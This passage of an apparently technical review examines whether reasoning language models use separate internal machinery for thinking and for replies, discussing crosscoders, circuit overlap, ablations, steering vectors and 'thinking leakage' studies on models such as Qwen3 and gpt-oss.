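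Strong features may be more reproducible than that figure implies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that reappear between runs carry most of the useful signal, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. We might therefore be able to match the strongest features of the two modes by comparing their directions in W_dec.

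A better solution is to train one dictionary on a balanced mixture of both conditions. Each feature then has the same index and direction in both, so researchers can compare how often it is active in each. A feature active on 5% of both reply and thinking tokens is shared, while one active on 5% of reply tokens and almost no thinking tokens may be part of a mechanism specific to replies. Zhang and colleagues used a single dictionary per layer to score both thinking and non-thinking responses, so their features are comparable across modes. But the two kinds of response still differed in style, and the features that differed most responded strongly to words such as "if" and "but". A common dictionary therefore solves the matching problem without removing the influence of the text.

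A crosscoder goes a step further. It reads a pair of activations, x_A and x_B, and computes one list of feature strengths z for both, but rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

x̂_A = W_A z + b_A
x̂_B = W_B z + b_B

Both conditions use a feature if its column is about equally long in W_A and W_B, but only condition B uses it if the column is close to zero in W_A. Researchers usually apply crosscoders to two models reading the same text, so that the activations pair up naturally. To compare the thinking and reply channels this way, they would need the same text in both, which would also remove the differences in style.

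Crosscoders can create false differences. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat-tuned version. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but the base model also encoded many of them. Most of the chat-only features found by a different design, BatchTopK, were genuine. A study of channels would need to check whether features that seem to exist only in the reply are also present elsewhere, because false reply-only features would look like evidence for a separate speaking system.

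### Movement during the thinking and the reply

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much activations change from one token to the next. Their score for a response of T tokens is

1/(T − 1) · Σ_t Σ_l W[t, l] · ‖h_t^l − h_{t−1}^l‖

The weights W[t, l] add up to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that change the activation most. The score was usually higher when a reasoning model answered correctly. Furuya and Tanimura computed it separately for the thinking and the reply to find out where this difference came from. For gpt-oss-20b, they used the analysis and final channels. The table shows how well each score distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

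| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, reply | gpt-oss-20b, thinking | gpt-oss-20b, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro, other fields | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

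Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal predicting correctness comes mainly from the thinking. They found this in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and question set that they tested. Four were ties, and in three the reply predicted correctness slightly better. The near ties were on GSM8K, where the reply to an easy problem can repeat the whole calculation. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how much of the work the reply contains. One shared policy would explain this as well as two systems would. Replies are also usually shorter than thinking passages, so their averages are noisier.

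Think mode does not change the same score consistently. In Qwen3-4B, switching thinking on raised it on integer mathematics problems but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that recalling facts dilutes the average in long thinking passages. A difference between modes on one kind of task may therefore reverse on another.

### Why separability is weak evidence

All three hypotheses predict that a classifier can read the channel from the activations. A classifier should also be able to read anything else that affects the next token, such as the text's language or topic, but people don't generally take this as evidence that a model has a separate system for French or for chemistry.

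Near-perfect separation is common. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), classifiers trained to separate different kinds of internal thought scored almost perfectly at most layers in four reasoning models. Part of the reason is that activations have many dimensions. A linear classifier in n dimensions can divide n + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are arranged in some special way. Activations in gpt-oss have 2,880 dimensions, so a linear classifier could separate 2,881 tokens even if they were labelled at random. Testing on new responses guards against this, but shows only that the label corresponds to something real in the activations, not that it is a separate mechanism or that later layers use it.

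The classifier may be detecting the text itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained classifiers on the same content inside thinking tags and reply tags, and found that style was a more reliable influence than the tags on which channel a text's activations resembled. The direction that Durr found could therefore mostly reflect style. Its value changes sharply at the closing tag, but the style changes there too.

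### Identical text and a known change of style

A researcher can separate the effect of the marker from the effect of the text by placing the same passage in both channels and comparing the activations token by token. The experiment should use one passage in the style of thinking and another in the style of a reply, with the same problem and roughly the same amount of text before each. The table gives invented projections for this experiment.

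| | In the thinking channel | In the reply channel |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in thinking style | −4 | −2 |
| Passage in reply style | 2 | 4 |

Ordinary responses supply only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ by 8. In the full table, style accounts for 6 of that difference and the marker for 2. If the marker's effect were about the same for every passage, it would look like a fixed offset. If it were much larger for sentences that explain something to the user than for bare calculations, the marker would be changing how the model processes text meant for a reader, which would be more relevant to the hypothesis of a separate speaking system.

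*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* used this method to study conversation roles in 25 open models. The researchers put the same 150 texts in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. The other 12 models did not meet the criterion, so even a label as important as who wrote a message need not produce distinctive activations throughout a model.

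For comparison, the researchers also changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text and measured how far the next-token predictions moved. The median effect was 8% of the effect of changing the role from user to assistant in models that could recognise their own messages, and 81% in models that neither marked nor recognised them. In the second group, a difference between roles could therefore be detectable and still affect predictions little more than changing one word.

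To find out whether models used the mark, the researchers edited the activations for the assistant's version of a text, replacing the values along eight directions per layer with those from the user's version. In all seven configurations tested, the models almost stopped claiming the text as their own but still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about its content and about arithmetic. Editing random directions changed the rate of claims by at most 0.15. The same method could be used to set a reply's channel coordinates to their values in the thinking channel. If the reply then turned into self-talk but remained correct and well suited to its reader, those coordinates would encode style.

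A study of channels also needs to compare them with a change of style that nobody would attribute to separate machinery. A researcher could compute a direction from informal to formal letters, or from plain prose to LaTeX, and run every test that Durr used on it. The difference between self-talk and polished explanation within the thinking channel would be even closer to the difference between channels. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* already provides vectors for backtracking and uncertainty, taken from distilled R1 models, that could be used for this comparison.

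It would be useful to measure how large the separation is on identical text, how well the results agree between subjects, and what share of the log-probability gap steering closes. If comparing informal with formal letters gave figures similar to those from comparing thinking with replies, style would be enough to explain the direction between thinking and reply. If the two channels differed far more than any pair of styles did, the excess would still have to come from particular heads, neurons or features. Suppressing those would show whether the model's thinking can do without them.

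## Circuits and ablations: which parts each channel needs

To learn which parts of a model a reply depends on, researchers damage or replace parts and see what changes. They can test components one at a time, or look for the whole set of components behind an ability, called a circuit, and compare the circuits for two abilities.

### Finding and comparing circuits

To find circuits, researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Each node has an edge to every later node because they all share the residual stream. A circuit for a task is a small set of edges that can still perform the task after researchers corrupt all the others.

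Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used subject-verb agreement as one of their tasks. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should predict a plural verb such as "are". After "The key on the cabinet", it should predict a singular one. The researcher runs the model on the first text but supplies the edges outside the circuit with activations from the second. The score m is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If m_C is the score with only the circuit intact and m_∅ is the score with every edge corrupted, the circuit's faithfulness is

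F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

For example, if the intact model scores 0.8, the fully corrupted model −0.7 and the circuit alone 0.6, then F = 1.3 / 1.5, or about 0.87.

Corrupting each edge would require a separate run of the model for every edge, so Hanna and colleagues estimated each edge's effect instead. They multiplied the change that corruption causes in the sending component's output by the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving component's input. They averaged this gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted text. Then they kept the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

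Researchers can compare two circuits in several ways. The Jaccard index is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Recall is the share of one circuit's edges that the other also contains. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the model performs one task when only the other task's circuit is intact.

A Jaccard index means little without a chance baseline. If two circuits each consist of 1,000 edges picked at random from a model's 10,000, then on average a tenth of the first circuit's edges, or 100, are also in the second. Together the circuits then contain 1,900 different edges, so the index is 100 / 1,900, or about 0.05. The standard deviation of the number of shared edges is about 9, so sharing 130 edges would be very unlikely by chance, even though it would raise the index only to 0.07.

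If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model, the expected index is roughly p / (2 − p). For circuits that contain a quarter of the nodes, it is 0.14. A study that compares sets of attention heads therefore needs a different baseline from one that compares edges. The index also can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger one's.

### Grammar and reasoning in five language models

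Hanna and colleagues asked whether language models separate language from thought, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. They chose five formal tasks testing grammar, word forms and word meaning, and five functional tasks testing reasoning, knowledge and keeping track of a situation. In one functional task the model must identify who received a bottle of water, and in another it must give a year later than 1842. Using 500 examples per task, they found circuits for these tasks in base models of 2 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

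| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit performs whose task |

An overlap index of 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one does not by itself show that the two are nearly separate, because two formal tasks overlapped hardly more than that. Likewise, a low overlap between a thinking task and a reply task would be uninformative without also measuring the overlap between two thinking tasks and between two reply tasks.

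All these figures are well above the random baseline. Average circuit sizes ranged from 0.7% to 3% of the model's edges, so random circuits of the same size would have an index between 0.004 and 0.015. But random edges are an easy baseline to beat, because some components matter for almost every task. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers. When the researchers removed the edges common to all the tasks, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

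Cross-task faithfulness gives more support for a division. Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, and the five formal tasks formed their own group. The same happened with circuits built from nodes or single neurons. The two measures can disagree because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the edges with large effects, and two circuits might have only a few edges in common but share the most important ones. The division is still weak, since a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task.

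The formal tasks do not test speaking to a reader, and these base models had no separate channels. The study is useful here for its method, especially its comparisons within each group.

### Think mode and no-think mode

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, applied the same type of circuit analysis to the two modes of Qwen3-8B. The circuits largely overlapped. They found no attention heads exclusive to the think-mode circuits, while no-think mode used many additional heads. They conclude that think mode selects efficient pathways from a common pool of heads and that no-think mode compensates with a broader set. This resembles a shared core with a gate, although the study compares the two modes, not a thinking passage and its reply.

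Park and colleagues' ablations add little to the case. They set the outputs of roughly 5 to 10 of the no-think heads to zero and tested the model in no-think mode. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30.0% to 36.6% on the 2024 problems and from 13.3% to 20.0% on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems, so each gain is two more problems solved. On another competition, AMC, the score fell from 67.4% to 61.4%. They did not ablate these heads in think mode, so we don't know whether think mode needs them.

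In the same paper, the researchers also removed heads that belonged to a circuit for answering trivia questions from two distilled R1 models. The 1.5-billion-weight model then scored zero on all four reasoning tests, but the 7-billion-weight model improved on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 50.0%. A collapse on every test probably reflects general damage, so it would be a mistake to infer that trivia heads do the reasoning.

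Setting an output to zero makes such damage more likely. Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are rarely zero, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Replacing an activation with its value from a similar prompt avoids much of this problem.

### What reasoning training adds

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports how much of a thinking model's advantage the hybrid model described earlier can recover. In the hybrid, a base model writes the text with some guidance from the thinking model.

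The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the average activation of each sentence in the thinking model's reasoning. They gave it only 5 to 15 features, so each one had to represent a broad kind of step, such as checking a result. They then gave the thinking model's text to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. At those tokens, they trained one steering vector for each kind of step, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength, to make the base model predict what the thinking model would write.

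When the hybrid generates text, both models read everything so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's strongest feature selects a steering vector, and the steered base model chooses the token. The share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is

(hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On the MATH-500 test, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the thinking model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 95.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and thinking models, or about 60%.

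The result depended heavily on how the thinking model had learned to reason. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three mathematics tests, while steering about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they recovered 8.5% on average, according to the paper's table. The paper's headline figure of 11% matches the average including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while distillation adds new ones.

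Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the first half of this conclusion. With the full method, the hybrids for these pairs recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20 and 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the hybrid steers only where the two models disagree, which requires running the thinking model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could time its own reasoning with a simple gate. The second half is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, poorly trained vectors could also explain the low recovery for distilled models.

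This matters for the study of channels because much of the evidence comes from distilled models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in which Durr found a direction from thinking to reply, is one of the models where the hybrid failed. On GSM8K, the base model scored 45.6%, the hybrid 44.0% and the distilled model 94.3%.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* examined the same pair of models and found a representation they share. The researchers computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations on the same reasoning text, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Each vector caused backtracking only in the distilled model. Vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem had much weaker effects, although random noise also produced some additional backtracking words.

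The vector from the base model seems to represent something more abstract than the words "wait" or "but", which leads to backtracking. It does not work by directly raising the probability of those words at the output. The vector was active in much text without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent, so other signals must contribute.

The two papers are compatible. The base model may have a representation that is useful for backtracking but lack the machinery that acts on it. Steering the base model would then have little effect, even with a well-chosen vector. Distillation could supply the missing machinery and connect it to the existing representation.

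The results in both papers fit a shared core with a gate, though not equally well. In the reinforcement-learning models, the core appears to exist before training, and much of what the models learn is when to use it. In the distilled model, at least some of the core's representations existed before distillation, but the parts that use them may be new. Both channels could still share those new parts, so this result does not count against a shared core.

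Neither paper provides much evidence about how models speak. No channel marker controls the hybrid's gate, and the tests scored answers to mathematics problems, which a model can get right without considering a reader. A model could reuse its base mechanisms for all its reasoning and still learn a separate way of addressing people.

### How replies draw on the thinking

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, traced how information passes from the thinking to the reply in three distilled R1 models. They first replaced the thinking with a statement that the thinking was finished. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 percentage points in the distilled models and about 5 points in the full R1.

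They then measured which tokens the attention heads attend to while the model writes its reply, using 100 responses per model and dataset. The reply tokens attended most to one another, substantially to the thinking, and very little to the think tags. This suggests that the reply tokens do not repeatedly attend to the tags, though the average covers all layers and heads and could hide a few heads that do. A single early head could also attend to the tags and pass the information on through the residual stream.

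Some heads in the middle layers, which Zhang and colleagues call Reasoning-Focus Heads, attended especially strongly to the thinking. In the Llama model, they were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 32. Their attention moved forward through the thinking in step with the reply, often stopping near a word such as "wait" that followed a finished solution. If the thinking contained a second solution or a check, some heads followed both passages at once. Few of the Reasoning-Focus Heads were also among the heads that score highest on standard tests for copying repeated patterns or retrieving facts from a long text.

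Attention to a token does not prove that the token affects the output, so the researchers also used patching. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. The model wrote its own thinking and reply for each question. The researchers padded the two responses to equal length and gave them matching final phrases, so that the token naming the answer was in the same position in both. They then patched one response by replacing its residual stream at one token and one layer with the value from the other response.

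They measured how much patching changed the difference between the two answers' scores. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the patched response favours the other answer as strongly as the source response did. Patching the answer token in the thinking gave values up to about 0.5. If the two original responses favour their own answers equally strongly, a value of 0.5 means the patched response favours neither answer. A single token near the end of the thinking therefore had a large influence, but usually not enough to reverse the reply completely.

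The effect of patching the thinking token faded in the later layers. At about the same depth, patching the reply's last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. We would expect both changes if middle-layer heads copied the answer from the thinking into the reply. These layers roughly match those of the Reasoning-Focus Heads, but Zhang and colleagues never ablated those heads, so other heads in the same layers may do the copying.

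Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found a stronger dependence on the thinking in a different task, counting records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. In think mode, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B listed the records before giving a total. When the researchers kept the finished list fixed and set the representations of the original records to zero, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they set the representations of the list to zero instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. The final count therefore came almost entirely from what the models had written in their thinking.

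Heads that carry information from the thinking to the reply are necessary for a useful reply, but they are not necessarily speaking machinery. In Simon's terms, they link two blocks and need not belong to either. They may also do the same work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that lost the constant term, −24, when simplifying an expression, after writing "C is 0" in its thinking. One of the Reasoning-Focus Heads had attended strongly to an earlier remark that another term was zero. This happened before any reply had begun, so that head is not specific to replies.

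A carrying head would be a better candidate if it selected information according to the reader. Suppose a fixed thinking passage contains both a definition of a fraction and a shortcut for simplifying one. The head might attend to the definition when the request comes from a child and to the shortcut when it comes from a mathematician. If inserting the head's output from the child's reply into the mathematician's made the definition appear there, the head would be helping to select what the reader is told. If the head fetched whatever came next in the thinking for both readers, it would be a general means of looking back through the text.

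### The missing double dissociation

None of these studies tests for a double dissociation between thinking and speaking. A limited search of papers from 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist.

Shan and colleagues came closest by comparing models' thinking and non-thinking modes. Without thinking, the models spread their attention over many records at once and then gave a total, while with thinking they looked up one record at a time. The researchers identified the heads most involved in each method and ablated each set in the mode where they had found it.

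| Ablation | Measure | Qwen3-8B, selected heads | Qwen3-8B, random heads | Gemma-4-E4B, selected heads | Gemma-4-E4B, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-think heads in no-think mode | Average change in the count, relative to the true number | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Think heads in think mode | Increase in failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
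| Think heads in think mode | Increase in wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

These results supply half of what Sternberg's test requires. The other half would be finding that ablating each mode's heads does little or no harm in the other mode, which the main results don't test. Knowing how many heads the two sets share would also help. Shan and colleagues ablated 32 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads in no-think mode and 128 in think mode. Random sets of those sizes would share three or four heads on average.

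Another of their experiments suggests that the method of counting matters more than the mode. When they turned thinking off and told the models to list the records in the reply, they found important parts of the same mechanism. A double dissociation between the heads for the two modes could therefore reflect two ways of counting.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* describes ablations of selected heads that evidently contribute to both finding the answer and announcing it. After an ablation, a model could keep writing text that resembled reasoning but never reach the phrase "The answer is", which by itself looks more like damage to speaking. But when the prompt already contained that phrase, the same kind of ablation could make the model copy the answer from a worked example or choose a wrong number from the problem.

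A proper test needs to separate the task from the channel. If the model only solves problems in its thinking and only explains them in its reply, a component that matters for explaining will look the same as one that matters for the reply channel. The researcher should measure both tasks in both channels, using the same problems. To test solving, the researcher would give the model half of a solution and ask it to work out the next step. To test explaining, the researcher would give it the whole solution and ask it to explain that same step to a particular reader. The explanation would be a draft in the thinking channel and the actual answer in the reply channel.

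| What an ablation harms | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Solving in both channels, but not explaining | Machinery for reasoning |
| Explaining in both channels, but not solving | Machinery for communication that both channels use |
| Both tasks in the reply, but neither in the thinking | Machinery specific to the reply, perhaps for formatting |
| Explaining in the reply only | Part of a speaking system that is active only in replies |

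A double dissociation would require one ablation that produces the first pattern and another that produces the second or fourth. A program could score the solutions. People like the intended reader could test the explanations by reading them and then trying a similar problem. An explanation with correct facts and a neat layout would not score well if these readers still could not apply the step.

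Researchers could find candidate components using pairs of prompts like those for subject-verb agreement. One request might come from a child and the other from a cardiologist, with the same thinking passage and the same reply up to "The patient had a". The score would be the model's preference for "heart" (as in "heart attack") over "myocardial" (as in "myocardial infarction"). The circuit behind this choice would contain components that respond to the reader. The researchers would need several such pairs, on different subjects, and should ablate the components on problems they did not use to find them.

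The ablation should apply wherever the component could act. Ablating a head only while the model writes its reply will usually leave the thinking intact, even if the thinking also depends on that head. Researchers should also replace activations with values from a matched prompt instead of zero, and compare the result with ablations of random heads in the same layers. Tests in no-think mode need another check because removing heads that attend to the empty think block could change the mode, not just the ability.

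Longer tasks will look more fragile under ablation because they have more steps that can fail. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of completing all of them is (1 − γ)^N. With a 5% error rate per step, a one-step explanation is correct 95% of the time but a ten-step solution only 60% of the time. In Shan and colleagues' study, removing six random heads from Gemma had a similar effect, raising failures on the next record by 6.7 points and wrong final counts by 56.7 points. Testing a single step in each task avoids this problem.

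Researchers need enough data to show convincingly that an ablation does no harm. If the intact model solves 80% of problems, testing it and the damaged model on 2,000 separate problems each would measure the difference to within about 2.5 percentage points. Even a precise finding of no harm could mean that other heads had compensated for the loss, so researchers should ablate groups of heads as well as single ones. They should also vary the strength of each ablation to guard against the kind of double dissociation that Plaut produced without separate modules.

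## Training one mode and measuring the other

A direct way to apply Sternberg's test is to train a model in one mode and then measure both. If the two modes share machinery, the untrained one should change too. Training has an advantage over ablation because it can improve an ability, and nobody would mistake an improvement for general damage.

A full test trains each mode in turn and covers many kinds of request, because even the shared toy model showed no transfer on some inputs. Most available experiments compare think mode with no-think mode, so they provide only indirect evidence about the thinking passage and the reply that follows it.

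### Partial separation in hybrid models

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. One learned from 80,000 solutions with thinking, one from 80,000 direct solutions, and a hybrid from 80,000 examples that mixed the two kinds in a ratio of 5 to 4. Comparing the hybrid with each single-mode model shows the effect of the other mode's examples. The table gives results on MATH-500, including the total number of reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm", across the whole test.

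| Training data | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Think | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid | Think | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Direct only | No-think | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Hybrid | No-think | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The direct solutions barely changed think mode, while the solutions with thinking changed no-think mode greatly. Transfer therefore seems to run in one direction. But direct solutions made up only about 7% of the tokens in the mixture, judging by the lengths in the table. The hybrid was also trained on about 36,000 direct solutions, compared with 80,000 for the model trained only on direct solutions. Either imbalance could produce the same asymmetry even if both modes shared a single policy.

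The size of the leak also varies a lot. On AIME 2024, the hybrid wrote one reflection word in all its no-think responses. Another model that Wang and colleagues trained on 80,000 mixed examples averaged 1,086 tokens in no-think mode on MATH-500, just over a third of the 2,971 in the table.

No-think replies got shorter when the training used more data, included a larger share of direct solutions, took the two kinds of solution from different problems, or added direct solutions only after the model had learned to think. With 20,000 examples, this last change cut the average no-think length on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that in mixed training a model learns how and when to reason at the same time, and that the thinking examples dominate the updates.

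Their final recipe used 140,000 examples and taught thinking first. Compared with mixed training, it cut no-think replies on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, no-think accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, while think-mode accuracy stayed at about 85%. The leaked reasoning had evidently been helping the model on those questions. *TACLer* (2026), a paper on efficient reasoning, similarly argues that a model trained only without thinking may compensate by writing more reasoning steps.

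Changing the data mix can thus shift the boundary between the modes while leaving think mode nearly unchanged, which is what we would expect if a model learns when to deliberate separately from how to deliberate. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls no-think mode "a softened form of thinking". It finds that changes to training do not fully separate the modes, so it separates them in the architecture instead.

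### How much of a no-think gain comes from think mode

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained hybrid models only in no-think mode and then measured where the gains came from. A model that learns to deliberate in its reply will score higher in no-think mode, even if it could already do better with thinking switched on. Liu and Honavar call a gain thinking leakage when it depends on behaviour that was already available in think mode.

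The experiments used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another family. Some versions were trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, others with supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and a third group with self-distillation, using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The test was 120 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

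To locate a model between the two modes, they computed a difference-in-means direction v in the original model at layer 20. It runs from the average activation over everything the model wrote in no-think mode to the average over everything it wrote in think mode. A trained model's drift is

Δπ = (π_1 − π_0) / ‖v‖

where π_0 and π_1 are the average projections of no-think activations onto this direction before and after training. A drift of 0 means that no-think mode has not moved along the direction. A drift of 1 means that it has moved as far as the original think mode.

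Accuracy can depend on both the weights and the position along v, which gives four outcomes. The table shows them for Qwen3-8B in no-think mode, before and after 500 steps of GRPO.

| | Original position along v | Position after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| **Trained weights** | 34.9% | 47.2% |

The scores of 17.8% and 47.2% come from ordinary tests. Liu and Honavar obtained 34.9% by counter-steering the trained model, which means subtracting Δπ · v from its activations at every token it generated. They estimated that the original model would score 27.3% with the same amount added, by interpolating between the amounts they tried.

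Training raised accuracy by 29.4 points. Undoing the drift removed 12.3 of these points and left 17.1. The share that disappears is the leakage ratio:

λ = (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 0.42

If we start from the original model, the same drift adds only 9.5 points, or 32% of the gain. Across all 15 trained models Liu and Honavar examined, the two estimates of the drift's effect differed by 2.6 points of accuracy on average. The remaining 17.1 points are not necessarily new ability in no-think mode, since they note that leakage along other directions could account for some of them.

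Nine of the trained models had improved and drifted towards think mode, and their leakage ratios ranged from 42% to 79%. The highest ratio came from a self-distilled Qwen3-8B, but damage from counter-steering may have inflated it, since counter-steering raised the share of responses stuck in repetition from 4.8% to 28.2%. The next highest ratio is 63%. Liu and Honavar checked for such damage by keeping only responses that ended normally, and 91% of the average loss remained. This check pools several models, so it does not rule out damage in the self-distilled one.

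A ratio can also be high because the rest of the gain is small. On Qwen3-8B, the drift accounted for 12 to 15 points with each training method. The rest of the gain was 17.1 points for GRPO, 8.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.2 for self-distillation.

Two MiniCPM models serve as a control for general damage from the intervention, which would lower accuracy. Training had made these models worse and moved them away from think mode, so undoing the drift meant pushing them towards it. This raised each model's accuracy by 1.7 points, and by 3.9 and 3.0 points when the push was twice as strong.

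The controls along other directions are weaker than they look. Liu and Honavar set the strength of each control intervention by how far training had moved the model along that direction. In the Qwen models that distance was close to zero, so these interventions could hardly have had an effect.

### What steering adds

Steering the original model along v, without any training, recovered 92% to 110% of the best trained model's gain. This is good evidence that a single direction can make a model deliberate in its reply. It is weaker evidence that training worked the same way, because the best results needed doses of 1.5 or 2 times the gap between the modes, whereas GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B about two thirds of the way across that gap. At a dose matching GRPO's shift, steering recovered about a third of the gain.

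At its best dose, the steered Qwen3-8B averaged 14,587 tokens per response, compared with 9,293 for the trained model, and scored slightly lower. Across the three models, steering produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words as training did for each point of accuracy gained. The vector seems to produce both the style of thinking text and the deliberation that improves answers.

The supervised fine-tuning results also suggest that style matters. The reasoning examples suited the Qwen models, which use words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in think mode. MiniCPM more often uses words such as "since" and "suppose". Most of the MiniCPM models trained on these examples, by fine-tuning or self-distillation, became less accurate and drifted away from think mode.

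### The direction towards a finished solution

Liu and Honavar also built a direction more relevant to speaking. They subtracted the average no-think activation from the average activation over the finished solutions that follow the thinking in think mode. If training had taught no-think mode to write better finished answers, its activations should have moved along this direction.

On average, the trained models drifted along v but hardly at all towards the finished solutions. Measured by Cohen's d, which divides the average shift across problems by its spread, drift averaged 3.15 along v and 0.02 towards the finished solutions. The second figure varied across the trained models, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The null result is clearest for the Qwen models, but d averaged 2.35 in MiniCPM's deep layers, and Liu and Honavar observe that the two directions are hardest to separate in that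 model.

When the researchers steered the original Qwen3-8B along this direction, the average response shrank from 4,268 tokens to 2,057. The rate of reflection words stayed the same, and accuracy fell from 17.8% to 15.9%. Steering can therefore make a model's solutions more concise without adding deliberation.

A shared policy that learned to deliberate more would produce the same null result, so the result does not establish that there is a separate speaking component that training left unchanged. The rewards and examples concerned mathematics, and rewarding correct answers provides little incentive to change how a model presents them. A better test would reward the model when readers understand its replies, then check whether the replies moved along the direction towards finished solutions while deliberation did not move.

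### Which mode moved

GRPO training in no-think mode reduced the distance between the two modes' average activations in Qwen3-8B from 15.43 to 7.18. Most of the movement was in the no-think average. After 500 steps, it had moved by 66.2% of the original distance, while the think average had moved by 10.2%. After 200 steps, the figures were 53.2% and 5.8%.

By this measure, the untrained mode moved about 15% as far as the trained one. That looks like limited transfer, but average activations are an incomplete measure of it. A model might solve many more problems in think mode while its average activation barely changed, because the text would still be deliberation about mathematics. Think mode also had little room to move in the direction of the training, since it already deliberated at length and the main lesson may have been to deliberate more.

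### A closing tag that nobody opened

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied the same effect by intervening on weights, activations and attention heads. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in no-think mode and tested them on 90 AIME problems, usually with two attempts at each. Accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.17 to 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the original model in think mode. The average no-think response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and from 1.3 to 13.0 reflection words.

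The training produced weight changes, ΔW. Zhu and colleagues scaled them up by running the model with weights W_0 + cΔW, where W_0 is the original weights and c is greater than 1. Accuracy rose to 0.72 at c = 3, and no setting beat the original think mode. With 180 responses per setting, the test could not have detected a small advantage, and the researchers explored the values of c on the same problems.

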